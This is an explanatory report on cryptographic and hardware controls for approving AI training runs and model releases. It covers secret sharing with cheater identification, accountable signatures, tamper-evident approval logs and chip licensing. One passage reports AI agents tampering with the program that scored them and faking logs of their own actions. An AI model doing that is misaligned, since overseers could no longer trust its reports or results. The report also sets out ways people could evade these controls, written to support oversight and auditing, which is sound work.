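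If one of the two shares is false, an honest approver knows it is the other person's, because he knows his own is real. In Ishai and colleagues' scheme, the server that collects the shares therefore gives each participant a separate list of cheaters, which is reliable if that participant is honest. With two approvers, each person's list can name the other, so the lists don't show an auditor who cheated.

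### Majority verdicts

If enough honest people take part, an outsider can sometimes identify the cheater from the shares alone. Brickell and Stinson credit McEliece and Sarwate with showing that k + 2e shares are enough when the threshold is k and at most e of the shares are false. With a threshold of two and one cheater, four shares are enough. Suppose the holders at positions 1 to 4 submit 4, 2, 5 and 8, with arithmetic modulo 11. The last three shares lie on the line 7 + 3x and the first doesn't, so holder 1's share is false. With only the first three shares, the three possible pairs give 6, 7 and 9 as the secret, and an outsider can't tell which is right.

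Adding check data reduces the number of people needed to three. *Universal Construction of Cheater-Identifiable Secret Sharing Against Rushing Cheaters* (Hayashi and Koshiba, 2017) describes two ways to use this data. In individual identification, each participant reaches a separate verdict, and an honest participant's verdict is reliable even if everyone else is cheating. In agreed identification, the participants publish their check data and decide by majority vote.

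A dishonest majority can make the vote identify an honest participant as the cheater. The cheaters rewrite their own check data so that their shares pass each other's checks and the honest participant's share fails. If the approvers are two company officers and an outside auditor, the officers could frame the auditor this way.

Voting also has to account for a rushing cheater, a participant who waits to see the others' submissions before making her own. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which each share has an authentication tag and all the tags depend on one hidden curve. A rushing cheater can wait until enough tags are public, reconstruct the curve, and make a valid tag for any false share.

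The usual remedy is to submit in two rounds. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, each participant submits a share and a masked tag, then reveals the mask only after all the shares are in. Hayashi and Koshiba similarly have participants send their shares first and their check data afterwards. Xu and colleagues' scheme suits larger groups because it can guarantee to identify cheaters only if they number less than a third of the threshold. The threshold must therefore be at least four to guarantee identifying even one cheater.

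In Brickell and Stinson's scheme, a cheater gains almost nothing by waiting to see the other holders' points before submitting her own, because the holders never reveal their check lines. With two holders, a cheater who submits first succeeds with probability 1/q, since her false point might land on the real line by accident and do no harm. If she sees the other point first, she can avoid the real line, and her chance rises to 1/(q − 1).

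Even with two rounds, a participant can read the other person's share and then withhold her own. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* (2024) that when a majority may be dishonest, protocols generally cannot guarantee that the honest participants get the result. Security definitions for this setting therefore allow a cheater to learn the result and then halt.

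### Commitments that the auditor already has

The auditor can avoid the honest-majority limit with reliable evidence from before the dispute, such as its own copy of Feldman's commitments.

In the running example, holder 1's false share, 4, fails Feldman's check and holder 2's true share, 2, passes, so the auditor can identify the false share without trusting either holder or taking a vote.

The commitments also distinguish the two cases in the earlier table. If the dealer had shared the secret 1 with the same slope, the commitments would be 2 and 8 instead of 13 and 8. Holder 1 can still use the dealer's method to compute a new share, but it won't match the commitments on file.

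The auditor must be sure those commitments are the originals. If holder 1 could supply 2 and 8 after the dispute began, her false share would pass and holder 2's real one would fail. All the approvers should therefore sign the commitments during the issuing ceremony, and the auditor should keep a copy made that day.

In a signature-based scheme that Ishai and colleagues describe, the server also has to know the dealer's verification key in advance to identify a cheater. The dealer signs every share and gives all the participants the same verification key. During recovery, the server rejects any share whose signature is invalid and groups the remaining participants by the key they present. A cheater can run the dealer's method herself to produce validly signed shares, but she will present a different key. The server then sees two groups and can't tell from the shares and keys alone which group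 has the dealer's key.

### Why the submission must be signed

The commitments prove that 4 is a false share, but not that holder 1 sent it. Unless she signed the message, she can plausibly claim that she sent 10 and that holder 2 wrote down the 4 himself, since anyone can make up a false number.

A secure connection doesn't replace a signature as proof of who submitted a false share. FROST is a standard method for signing jointly with shares of a Schnorr key. The RFC Editor's *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (2024) explains how a coordinator can find an invalid contribution by testing each one against its sender's public key. The standard assumes an authenticated channel, so the coordinator knows who sent each message. But with an ordinary encrypted connection, the coordinator usually can't prove the sender's identity to an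 auditor, because it could have fabricated the record.

The signature must also cover the approval package. In the example of package-bound keys, holder 1's correct value was 8 for the original package and 4 for the version with a changed compute budget. If she signed only the number 8, holder 2 could claim it was her answer for the changed package, where it is wrong. Her signature should therefore cover the package's hash and serial number, her value, and its proof. In Asharov and Orlandi's protocol, the signature must similarly cover the question as well as the answer. Otherwise a cheater could give a valid answer to a different question, and the other side couldn't prove it had asked something else.

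To make a case against holder 1, holder 2 would give the auditor four things:

- the commitments that all the approvers signed at the ceremony
- the record that links holder 1 to her public signature key
- the approval package
- the signed message with her value and proof

The auditor checks the signature, computes holder 1's public value from the commitments and checks the proof. If the signature is valid but the proof fails, the signed value is evidence against holder 1 that any outsider can verify.

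This evidence meets Asharov and Orlandi's main requirements. It convinces a judge whenever an honest participant has caught someone cheating, and nobody can produce it against an honest participant. It also doesn't expose the honest participant's secrets, because neither approver has to reveal a share.

If an issuing ceremony fails, the approvers can investigate more directly. The key will never be used, so they could reveal the random numbers they committed to and repeat the calculation to see who first departed from the protocol. Cohen and colleagues caution that this simple approach is hard to prove secure if a cheater halts after learning the result. In their method, participants reveal selected values in a set order so that honest participants can clear themselves.

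Ordinary signatures reintroduce a computational assumption, since someone who could break them could frame an approver. Some signatures need no such assumption, but each verifier checks them differently, so two verifiers can disagree about whether a signature is valid. *Unconditionally Secure Signature Schemes Revisited* (Swanson and Stinson, 2011) therefore includes formal rules for resolving disputes. For approvals, it is simpler to add the post-quantum signature suggested earlier.

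### When the cheater stays silent

An approver can run the auditor's check on her own device before she sends anything, so she gains nothing by signing a false value that will convict her. If she wants to spoil an approval, she can send an unsigned value, which the others should ignore, or send nothing. Asharov and Orlandi describe the same problem, in which a cheater stops responding when she sees that her answer would expose her, and the honest side has a suspicion but no evidence.

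Signed false values would therefore come mostly from faulty software or a compromised device. In *Separating Broadcast from Cheater Identification*, Kondi and Ravi (2025) make the related point that institutions that already trust each other somewhat are likely to accept that an outside attacker has compromised one party's machine, so they need to know which machine to repair.

A protocol has identifiable abort if it identifies a culprit whenever it fails. *Secure multi-party computation with identifiable abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2014) began the systematic study of this property. In its standard form, all the honest participants must agree on at least one cheater. This requires a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. Without one, if Bob complains that Alice's private message never arrived, nobody else can tell whether she failed to send it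 or he is lying.

Broadcast can be slow or expensive, so Kondi and Ravi drop the requirement that honest participants agree. One may identify a cheater while another identifies someone else or sees no failure, but each accusation comes with evidence that an outside auditor can check. With three approvers, at most one of them dishonest, their method for sending a value works like this:

1. Holder 1 signs her value and sends it to the other two.
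2. Each of them signs and forwards what arrived, or signs a statement that nothing did.
3. Two different values with holder 1's signature prove that she cheated. Two signed statements that nothing arrived prove that she didn't respond. Otherwise, the others accept her value.

Two statements are enough because at least one must come from an honest approver. Kondi and Ravi separate evidence of cheating from evidence of silence so that the participants can punish silence less harshly, since a network fault may have caused it.

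The method takes little computing time. Kondi and Ravi used it to build a joint signing system whose computation took 15 milliseconds with three participants and 480 milliseconds with ten, even when the system had to identify a cheater.

It also needs an honest majority, so it can't help two approvers who distrust each other. Suppose holder 2 signs a statement that nothing arrived from holder 1. Either she sent nothing or he discarded her message. If his statement is enough to convict her, he can frame her, but if it isn't, she can send nothing without anyone being able to prove it. Kondi and Ravi prove that no method avoids this dilemma over private connections when half or more of the participants may be dishonest, even if everyone has a registered signature key.

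The method also relies on messages arriving by a known deadline, because otherwise a message that was never sent can't be told apart from one that is late. A deadline of several days is workable for human approvers and rules out most network delays, but an approver could still miss it because of illness or a lost device.

Routing every message through one coordinator doesn't solve the problem either. Kondi and Ravi point out that a malicious coordinator can drop an honest participant's messages and make her look responsible. An AI company that runs the approval server could make an outside approver seem absent in the same way. The approver can protect herself by also sending her signed decision to the other approvers and the auditor.

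### What the mathematics can attribute

Ishai and colleagues define a cheater as a participant who submits a share different from the one the dealer assigned, whatever the motive. An approver who submits a share corrupted by her disk is therefore a cheater. The definition excludes an approver who uses a correct share to approve a reckless run, and two approvers who secretly pool their shares, because none of them submits a false share.

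Even the strongest evidence identifies only the signing key, not who used it. Gordon, Katz and colleagues observe in *Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure* that almost all existing protocols of the kind they study don't distinguish dishonest participants from honest ones whose signing keys have been stolen. If an approver says that a thief used her key, nobody can tell from the signature whether she is lying.

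In the table below, only submitting a false share is cheating in the cryptographic sense. The last column lists evidence an investigator could look for outside the protocol.

| Conduct | What the protocol records | Can the mathematics attribute it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False share | A signed value that fails its check | Yes, to the signing key | Examination of the device, to separate intent from a fault or a break-in |
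| Silence | No message by the deadline | Only with an honest majority, and without the reason | The approver's explanation and delivery records |
| Refusal | A signed "no" for a particular package | Yes, to the signing key; an unsigned refusal looks like silence | The approver's reasons |
| Outage | No message by the deadline | No, it looks like silence | Network and server logs |
| Stolen key | A valid signature | No, it points to the key's owner | Theft reports, access logs and the device |
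| Lent key | A valid signature | No, it points to the key's owner | Witnesses, camera footage or location records |
| Share given under orders | A valid approval | The approval, but not the order | Messages and testimony |
| Careless approval | A valid approval | The approval, but not the carelessness | Review notes and time spent on the package |

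## Recording an approval so that an outsider can audit it

An auditor usually arrives months after a training run or release and must rely on whatever evidence the company kept. She needs to establish which package the approvers considered, who said yes or no, when, and why. Ordinary digital signatures are better for most of this record than secret sharing, which Shamir invented to control who can recover a secret, not to record who did.

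### Five ways to record an approval

The table compares an editable ticket with four cryptographic methods. Two of the four are threshold signatures, which require a minimum number of approvers to sign together. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) distinguishes private threshold signatures, which hide who signed, from accountable ones, which identify the signers.

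| Method | What a forger needs | Shows who approved? | Records a refusal? | Can release a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable ticket | An administrator's access or a stolen login | Only the account, and an administrator can change it | Yes, but an administrator can delete it | No |
| Two ordinary signatures | Both approvers' private keys | Yes | Yes, if the approver signs a "no" | No |
| Verifiable shares | Enough shares to meet the threshold | Yes, if each value comes with a proof, but not once holders have pooled their shares | No | Yes |
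| Private threshold signature, such as FROST | Enough shares to meet the threshold | No | No | No |
| Accountable threshold signature | Enough approvers' private keys | Yes, either to everyone or only to an auditor | No | No |

Boneh and Komlo give the example of a bank where three of five executives must authorise a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, an accountable signature identifies the three who signed. With a private signature, any of the ten possible groups of three could have signed, so every executive can deny taking part.

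The machine that coordinates a FROST signing can identify who contributed, but the finished signature doesn't contain that information. If the company runs that machine, the auditor has to rely on the company's own list of signers.

Verifiable shares and both kinds of threshold signature record only agreement. The RFC Editor's FROST specification, for example, leaves it to the application to detect who didn't take part. An approver who wants a refusal on the record has to sign a "no" with her own key.

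### When two signatures are enough

The simplest accountable scheme is a set of ordinary signatures. Each approver creates her own key pair, and the verifier accepts a decision if it has enough valid signatures from a list of known public keys. Boneh and Komlo call this scheme "trivial" and note that it is widely used, for example in Bitcoin transactions that need several signers.

The main drawback of keeping a separate signature for each approver is that every extra signer makes the combined signature longer. Silvio Micali, Kazuo Ohta and Leonid Reyzin published an early compact alternative, the accountable-subgroup multisignature, in 2001. Compactness hardly matters for two approvers, because a signature in the common Ed25519 system takes 64 bytes, so merging two into one would save only 64 bytes per training run.

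Unlike secret sharing, separate signatures also need no dealer and create no joint key that two approvers could steal. An approver who loses her key can replace it without new shares for everyone else. If a company only needs to record a yes or a no, two signatures are enough, and secret sharing complicates the system without improving the record.

That conclusion doesn't hold when the approvers have to release a key. A signature can't decrypt a model's weights. A server could hold the decryption key and release it when given two valid signatures, but then anyone who controls the server can use the key without the signatures. Splitting the key among the approvers removes that single point of control, at least until they recover the key. The company should still collect a signature from each approver as a record of the approval.

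A joint signature is also useful when the receiving equipment accepts only one key. In Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin, each side of a payment channel has exactly one key. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (Gerhart, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a group to share one side's key while looking like a single signer to the other side. With a group of four, the method added 3.8 milliseconds to each payment. An AI company might need something similar if its cloud provider accepts only one approval key per customer. The company could keep the individual signatures in its own records.

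### Identifying the signers only to an auditor

A company may want to prove publicly that enough people approved a release without naming them, perhaps to protect them from threats or lobbying. Boneh and Komlo's scheme, TAPS, does this. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The approvers make an accountable signature on the package.
2. A combiner, the machine that assembles the result, encrypts that signature so that only the holder of a tracing key can read it.
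3. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted contents are a valid signature from enough approvers.
4. Anyone can check the proof, but only the holder of the tracing key can find out who signed.

If the company publishes the tracing key, TAPS becomes an ordinary accountable scheme. If it destroys the key, nobody can trace the signers. The company could split the key among several parties so that no single auditor could identify the approvers. In one of Boneh and Komlo's versions, a signature for three approvers contains 18 numbers or group elements, which total 576 bytes if each takes 32 bytes.

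TAPS doesn't control what the tracer does. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises it for leaving tracing "unrestrained" and adds hidden witnesses to the process. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) objects to the centralised design of TAPS. For a company with three approvers, a simpler safeguard is to log every use of the tracing key and tell the approvers about it.

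### NIST's work on threshold schemes

NIST is collecting threshold schemes for public study but has not yet chosen any. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the process in January. Teams submit short previews, then full packages. A period of public analysis follows, leading to a report that may recommend further steps.

By mid-October, teams had presented previews in three rounds. NIST lists 26 write-ups from the first, 10 from the second and 24 from the third. They include FROST, a verifiable secret sharing scheme called PiVer, and several threshold versions of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. Each full package must contain a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. As of November, NIST's page listed no confirmed deadlines for the packages.

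NIST's notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022, and the FROST specification is informational, not an official internet standard. This gives a company that wants an officially standardised method today another reason to use ordinary signatures for the record.

### Pooling shares off the record

Suppose holders 1 and 2 of the 2-of-3 key from the earlier examples tell each other their shares, 10 and 2. Each can then work out the key, 7, and use it alone. An auditor would find no evidence of this, because neither holder submitted a false share or failed a check.

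They have also learned the whole line, 7 + 3x, so they can compute holder 3's share, which is 5, and use it to release a value in her name with a valid proof. The record should therefore rely on a separate signature key for each approver. Holder 3 generated her own key, and the others can't compute it from their shares.

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) tries to deter holders from pooling their shares by letting one colluder prove what the others did. If the dealer signed every share, possession of another person's signed share would be proof of collusion, but colluders can remove the signatures before exchanging shares. They can also avoid exchanging shares by using multiparty computation, in which several machines jointly calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. A dishonest dealer, who knows all the shares, could also frame an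 honest holder.

The solution requires anyone who recovers the secret early to compute an enormous number of hashes. One computer can do this quickly, but a multiparty computation would be far too slow. At least one colluder therefore has to compute the hashes on a single machine, and their inputs are evidence against the other colluders.

The punishment could work like this:

1. Each holder pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules.
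2. The dealer shares the secret and sets the earliest date for recovering it.
3. If colluders recover it sooner, one of them can send the evidence to the contract.
4. The contract confiscates a betrayed colluder's deposit and could pay part of it to the informer.

Dziembowski and colleagues prove that the dealer and all the other holders together can't frame an honest holder, except with negligible probability. They also prove that colluders who break the rule only some of the time expose themselves to punishment almost as often.

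The scheme requires extra computation even when everyone is honest, because the participants must compute some hashes jointly while sharing the secret. In the version for thresholds such as 2-of-3, this takes 2,304 joint computations with three holders and 256-bit hashes.

The scheme also depends on colluders being willing to betray each other. If enough holders to meet the threshold trust each other completely, they count as one person in the model, and the scheme offers no protection. Two officers who pool their shares on their employer's orders might be in that position, especially if the company paid their deposits. An outside approver would have more reason to inform on an officer.

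The evidence is also meaningless once the holders have lawfully recovered the secret, so the scheme could suit a single-use key that must stay secret until a release date, but not a key that approvers recover repeatedly. It also needs a dealer, who knows the secret from the start.

### What each record should contain

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that AI companies would make before acting on a decision. It would list the decision-maker, the sources of the evidence, and any objections raised in advance and who raised them. It would also note whether the company could still halt or reverse the decision, and how things turned out. The record would cover earlier choices that shape a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

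An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see only a summary showing that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely. The company would have to give a reason and an end date for anything else it withheld.

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. They base their case on older practices, such as auditors signing accounts, rather than on a trial at an AI company. Still, the record takes little effort to keep, and one company can start without waiting for others.

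Their most useful warning concerns objections that a company logs only after it has decided. The record then shows that "dissent was heard rather than that it could have changed anything". For a two-person rule, the order of the entries therefore matters as much as their contents:

1. The request, with the hash of the approval package, a serial number, the names of the approvers and a deadline.
2. Any challenge, signed by whoever makes it, and a signed answer from the person responsible for the package.
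3. Each approver's signed yes or no, with written reasons and the hashes of every challenge and answer so far.
4. The start of the run or release, with the hash of the approvals.
5. The outcome, including any incident and any later reversal.

Logging the request first prevents the company from hiding a package that the approvers refused. If each decision includes the hashes of the challenges, an approver can't easily deny having received them, although she may not have read them. The company should set a minimum time between the last answer and the first approval, since an objection logged a minute before the decision probably couldn't have changed it.

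*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a similar record for people who decide whether a halted AI agent may resume. The system writes the evidence, and the person adds a decision, its scope and a rationale. One signature covers both parts, so neither the system nor the person can change their part unnoticed. The format also fixes details such as the order of the fields, so that the same data always produces the same bytes and therefore the same hash.

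When several people must sign, Fernandez's format requires them all to sign the same decision and rationale, so someone who disagrees can only withhold a signature. In an approval record, each approver should instead sign a separate decision with her own reasons.

### A log that the company can't quietly rewrite

Signatures show whether anyone has changed an entry, but not whether anyone has deleted one. A hash chain fixes part of this problem. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry or removing one from the middle breaks every later link.

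Fernandez's log uses a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. In 500 tests, the software detected every attempt by an attacker without the key to modify, delete, reorder or forge entries. In an approval system, though, the company would probably hold the key and could use it to rebuild the whole chain with different contents. The tests also didn't include deleting the newest entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

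To solve both problems, the company sends the latest hash to the auditor and each approver after every entry. If the company later rewrites or shortens the log, it won't match the hashes they kept. The auditor and approvers should also compare hashes with each other, in case the company keeps one log for the auditor and another for the approvers.

The copies also help show when an entry was made. An entry can't be older than the one whose hash it contains. If an outsider received the latest hash at 17:00, every entry leading up to it existed by then. Without these limits, a thief with an approver's old key could sign an approval and backdate it.

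The company might also leave an approver's refusal out of the log. To guard against this, the log should immediately return a signed receipt that commits it to including the refusal. If the refusal is missing later, the receipt proves the omission. An approver who gets no receipt should send her signed refusal straight to the auditor.

Fernandez suggests a Merkle tree for logs that several organisations share. The tree combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, so about ten hashes are enough to prove that a log of 1,000 entries contains a particular entry. Fernandez also suggests recording the final hash in a public log. The hash reveals nothing useful about the package, as long as the package is too varied for outsiders to guess or is hashed together with a long random string.

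AI systems must not be able to edit the log either. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in 2026 in which AI agents tampered with the program scoring them and faked the logs of their own actions. They conclude that the system monitoring an agent should write the record of the agent's actions.

### What a test of 7,000 approvals shows

Fernandez also tested whether the software enforces a k-of-n rule. The test had three signers and ran each of seven scenarios 1,000 times.

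| Submitted signatures | Signatures required | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | Accepted |
| Alice and Bob | 2 | Accepted |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | 3 | Accepted |
| Alice | 2 | Rejected: too few |
| Alice and Bob | 3 | Rejected: too few |
| Alice and a forgery of Bob's | 2 | Rejected: invalid |
| Alice twice | 2 | Rejected: duplicate signer |

These results show that the software correctly counts valid signatures from different people. This check matters because a program that counted Alice twice would defeat the two-person rule. But the 1,000 repetitions add little evidence, because the code does essentially the same thing each time.

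The test also provides almost no evidence of how hard it is to forge a signature, because the forger signed with a random key, which would not be expected to work even once in far more than 1,000 attempts. Confidence that forgery is hard comes from years of research on Ed25519. Software generated all the events, so the test doesn't show whether people would review what they sign. Fernandez acknowledges that someone with a valid key can sign a malicious decision and that the system will accept it.

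In one experiment, Fernandez submitted the same valid record 1,000 times within the permitted five minutes. The software accepted all 1,000 copies when it checked only the record's age, but just one when it also checked for repeated serial numbers. Checking serial numbers would matter even more at an AI company, which would need a much longer time limit because approvers may take days to review a package.

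The list of authorised public keys needs equal protection. An administrator who secretly added a second key under an invented name could satisfy a 2-of-3 rule alone. In Fernandez's design, any change to the list requires its own signed decision.

### Evidence that outlasts today's cryptography

A dispute over a release might reach court ten years later. If someone can forge the signatures that approvers use today by then, a valid signature alone would prove very little.

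*Proof in a Bottle* (Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates, 2026) addresses this problem for verifiable shares that use Pedersen commitments. A quantum computer would let a holder forge a share, though it wouldn't reveal the secret. Different groups of holders could then recover different secrets, all of which would appear correct.

The proposed remedy is to commit to the shares before forging them becomes feasible. For each holder, the dealer hashes the holder's number, the share and a long random string, and posts the hash in a public ledger that nobody can rewrite. A forger who later had a quantum computer would also have to match that hash, which would take about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit hash.

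An auditor can trust an old signature on an approval if she knows that it existed before anyone could forge it. Suppose her copy of the log from January 2027 includes the hash of a signed approval. If someone learns to forge the signature in 2035, they still can't insert a new approval into that copy.

This works only if the company posts the hash before the signatures become forgeable. Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates also assume that the ledger will switch to post-quantum security in time, since an attacker could otherwise rewrite it. Keeping offline copies with several outsiders reduces the dependence on any one ledger. The company should also hash the whole log again with a stronger hash function before the current one becomes weak, and send out the new hash.

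A hash is useless without the document it was computed from. The company therefore has to keep the package, the test reports and the exact version of the model for as long as anyone might dispute the decision. The outside approver should also keep the documents she received.

### Auditing an invented release

Suppose a company releases a model on its own servers under a 2-of-3 rule. The approvers are two officers and an outside approver, and the auditor is a fourth person. The weights stay encrypted until two approvers release their values. The log contains six entries about the release:

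| Entry | Time logged | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 12 January, 10:00 | Request with the package's hash |
| 42 | 14 January, 09:30 | Outside approver's signed no: the cybersecurity test covered an earlier version of the model |
| 43 | 15 January, 16:05 | First officer's signed yes, with reasons |
| 44 | 15 January, 16:07 | Second officer's signed yes, with the same reasons word for word |
| 45 | 16 January, 08:00 | Start of the release |
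| 46 | 19 January, 11:20 | Answer to the outside approver's objection, dated 14 January |

The auditor first recomputes the hash chain. It matches both the hash she received on the evening of 15 January and the outside approver's copy, so the first four entries existed by then and nobody has changed them since. A hash from 19 January confirms the other two entries.

Next, she checks the signatures against the public keys from the issuing ceremony. All three are valid. Two approvers agreed, so the release satisfied the rule despite the refusal. She then compares the log with the company's files and finds five discrepancies.

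| Step and discrepancy | What the auditor can prove | What she has to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The archived test report doesn't match its hash in the package. | The archived file isn't the report in the approved package. The outside approver's copy matches the hash and contains a failed test that the archived file lacks. | Who replaced the file, and whether it was a deliberate deletion or a later correction |
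| 2. The original report gives the hash of a different model version. | The test covered another version, and the package showed this before the officers signed. | Whether the officers noticed, and why they accepted it |
| 3. The answer to the objection appears in the log three days after the release. | The answer wasn't in the log when the officers decided. | Whether somebody wrote it on 14 January and showed it to them |
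| 4. The officers approved two minutes apart with identical reasons. | The text is identical, and both signatures are valid. | Whether one copied the other or they wrote the reasons together after a long discussion |
| 5. A server log shows that someone decrypted the weights on 14 January. | The log contains no approval from before that date. | Whether the server's clock and log are reliable, and how anyone got the key |

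For the third discrepancy, emails or the document's editing history might show when the answer was written and who received it. Even if the officers had read the answer, the company broke its own rule by not logging it before they decided.

The fourth looks suspicious but could be innocent. The auditor should interview the officers separately and ask each to explain the outside approver's objection before showing them the record. An officer who can't explain it probably didn't review the package properly, but the auditor is judging that from his answers and can't prove it from his signature.

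The early decryption is the most serious finding and the hardest to explain. Two approvers may have pooled their shares, the machine that encrypted the weights may have kept a copy of the key, or the server's clock may have been wrong. The approval log is consistent with all three, so the auditor should secure the server and its backups before she interviews anyone who could alter them.

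## Making the computers or the model weights wait for approval

In the invented audit, someone decrypted the weights a day before the officers approved the release. A log can only record such a breach, so preventing it requires an enforcement point that blocks decryption without approval.

The approvers' power to physically prevent an action depends on whether it needs a secret. Encrypted weights are useless without their key. If the approvers hold that key as shares and nobody has another copy, they can stop a release by withholding their shares, even if the chief executive orders it. Starting a training run needs chips, code and data but no secret. An engineer who has all three can begin without any approver's share, unless a scheduler, a cloud provider or the chips themselves reject unsigned jobs. The approvers' control over training is therefore only as strong as the control over whichever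 of these checks for signatures.

### Locking the weights to a joint key

Threshold decryption, which Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel introduced in 1989, is more practical for weights than the package-bound key. Anyone can encrypt a file with the approvers' joint public key, but decrypting it requires enough of their key shares. In the running example, the joint key is 7 and the joint public key is 2^7 mod 23 = 13.

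1. When training ends, the cluster encrypts the weights with a new ordinary key.
2. It picks a random number, say 5, and computes a mask, 13^5 = 4. It hides the ordinary key behind the mask and stores the result with 2^5 = 9. Then it erases the 5, the mask, the ordinary key and the unencrypted weights.
3. To approve a release, holder 1 computes 9^10 = 18 and holder 2 computes 9^2 = 12.
4. Combining these as before gives 18^2 ÷ 12 = 4, which is the mask. The mask uncovers the ordinary key, and the ordinary key decrypts the weights.

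The approvers can prove their values are correct in the same way as for the package-bound key. Values for one file don't unlock another, because the cluster picks a new random number for each file. But the values aren't tied to the conditions of the file's release, so each approver should also sign an approval package that includes the encrypted file's hash.

The weights are unencrypted on the cluster during training, and again on the server that runs the model after the approvers unlock the file. Anyone who copies them at either point can use them without approval.

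### Machines that can refuse

A scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to the chips in a cluster. A company could add a rule that rejects any large job unless it comes with an approval package and enough valid signatures. The scheduler would compare the hashes in the package with hashes of the actual code, configuration and data. This takes only ordinary software, so it is the obvious place to begin. But the administrators who maintain the scheduler can remove the rule, so changes to it should also need two people's approval.

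A company that rents its chips could ask the cloud provider to enforce the approval rule. Ansari rates refusal by cloud providers as deployable now, since providers already suspend accounts and limit how many chips a customer can use. But a provider has no control over chips the developer owns, and a customer it refuses can try another provider.

Hardware security modules, the devices that protect the internet's root key, can hold the approvers' shares and use them without revealing them, which prevents someone from copying a share. The modules don't control what a server does with the weights once it has them.

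Attested secure processors extend protection to that server. They run software in an area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and they sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running there. The approvers could release the key only to a processor running the approved model with its approved filters. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 chips have this feature but that it didn't yet work across several chips at once, while frontier training runs use thousands. Similar technology in Intel processors has a long history of successful attacks, and designers generally don't try to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari therefore concludes that the technology still needs research before anyone relies on it to govern AI training.

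Model locking would close the gap during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that encrypt any weights leaving them. Researchers could train and test a model, but deploying it elsewhere would require a key from an outside body, or from several parties acting together. The paper cites an estimate that model locking would take one to five years to develop. It wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model on the chips that trained it, so it is better suited to controlling the release of weights than internal use.

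### Chips that need a licence

Chips could also be designed to stop working unless their owner keeps renewing a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a licence that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that measures the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. In one design Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of normal performance. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some of its processors.

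The licence needs a digital signature to prevent forgery, a serial number that must always increase to prevent reuse, and a device number to prevent one licence from working on several chips. The meter and throttle need protection too, because the licence is useless if the owner can alter either of them.

An expiring licence can serve as an off-switch for a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop. The owner gains nothing by blocking a renewal, because the chip stops when its licence expires. Since the owner could also block a refusal, a chip that needs approval should treat silence as a refusal.

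O'Gara and colleagues leave open how several parties could jointly issue licences and how to check those licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. A Merkle tree, suggested earlier for shared logs, might help with both. The approvers would sign one hash covering the licences for 100,000 chips, and each chip would need about 17 more hashes to confirm that its licence was included.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version in firmware, the low-level software built into a device, could be ready within a year. It could run on existing chips, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

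### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In the most ambitious proposal, from Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything going in and out of the chip. It could refuse a training run unless particular authorities had signed for that exact run. It could also require tests at regular intervals and block further training if the model failed one. The authorised parties could update these rules later. They might be the chip's owner alone or a group of governments, all or most of which would have to sign the update.

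*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the guarantee processor needs a reliable clock to enforce any rule that depends on time. Otherwise, an owner could set the clock back and keep using an expired approval.

If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements about its work. It could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect high physical security to take several years. They acknowledge that whoever sets the rules would gain great power over the chips' owners. A partial remedy is a permanent list of small or harmless jobs that a chip will run without a licence.

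Ansari would accept such hardware even if it could be broken, as long as cheating cost companies more than complying and a state's cheating left traces an inspector could find. Commercial developers would mostly attack the software. A state with a specialised laboratory could open individual chips, but opening thousands would be impractical. A backdoor inserted during manufacture is a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in the production run.

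The table compares the options. Most of the evidence in the last column is useful only if an outsider receives it before whoever switched off the control can delete it.

| Enforcement point | Readiness | Who could switch it off | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler rule | Ordinary software | The cluster's administrators | A changed rule, or chip use without a matching approval |
| Cloud provider's refusal | Deployable now | The provider, or a customer who moves elsewhere | Billing records |
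| Key hardware | On sale now | Whoever holds its administrator credentials | The device's log and broken seals |
| Attested processor | On sale, but not ready to govern large training runs | The chip maker, through new firmware, or an owner who breaks into the chip | An attestation naming different software, but possibly nothing after a physical attack |
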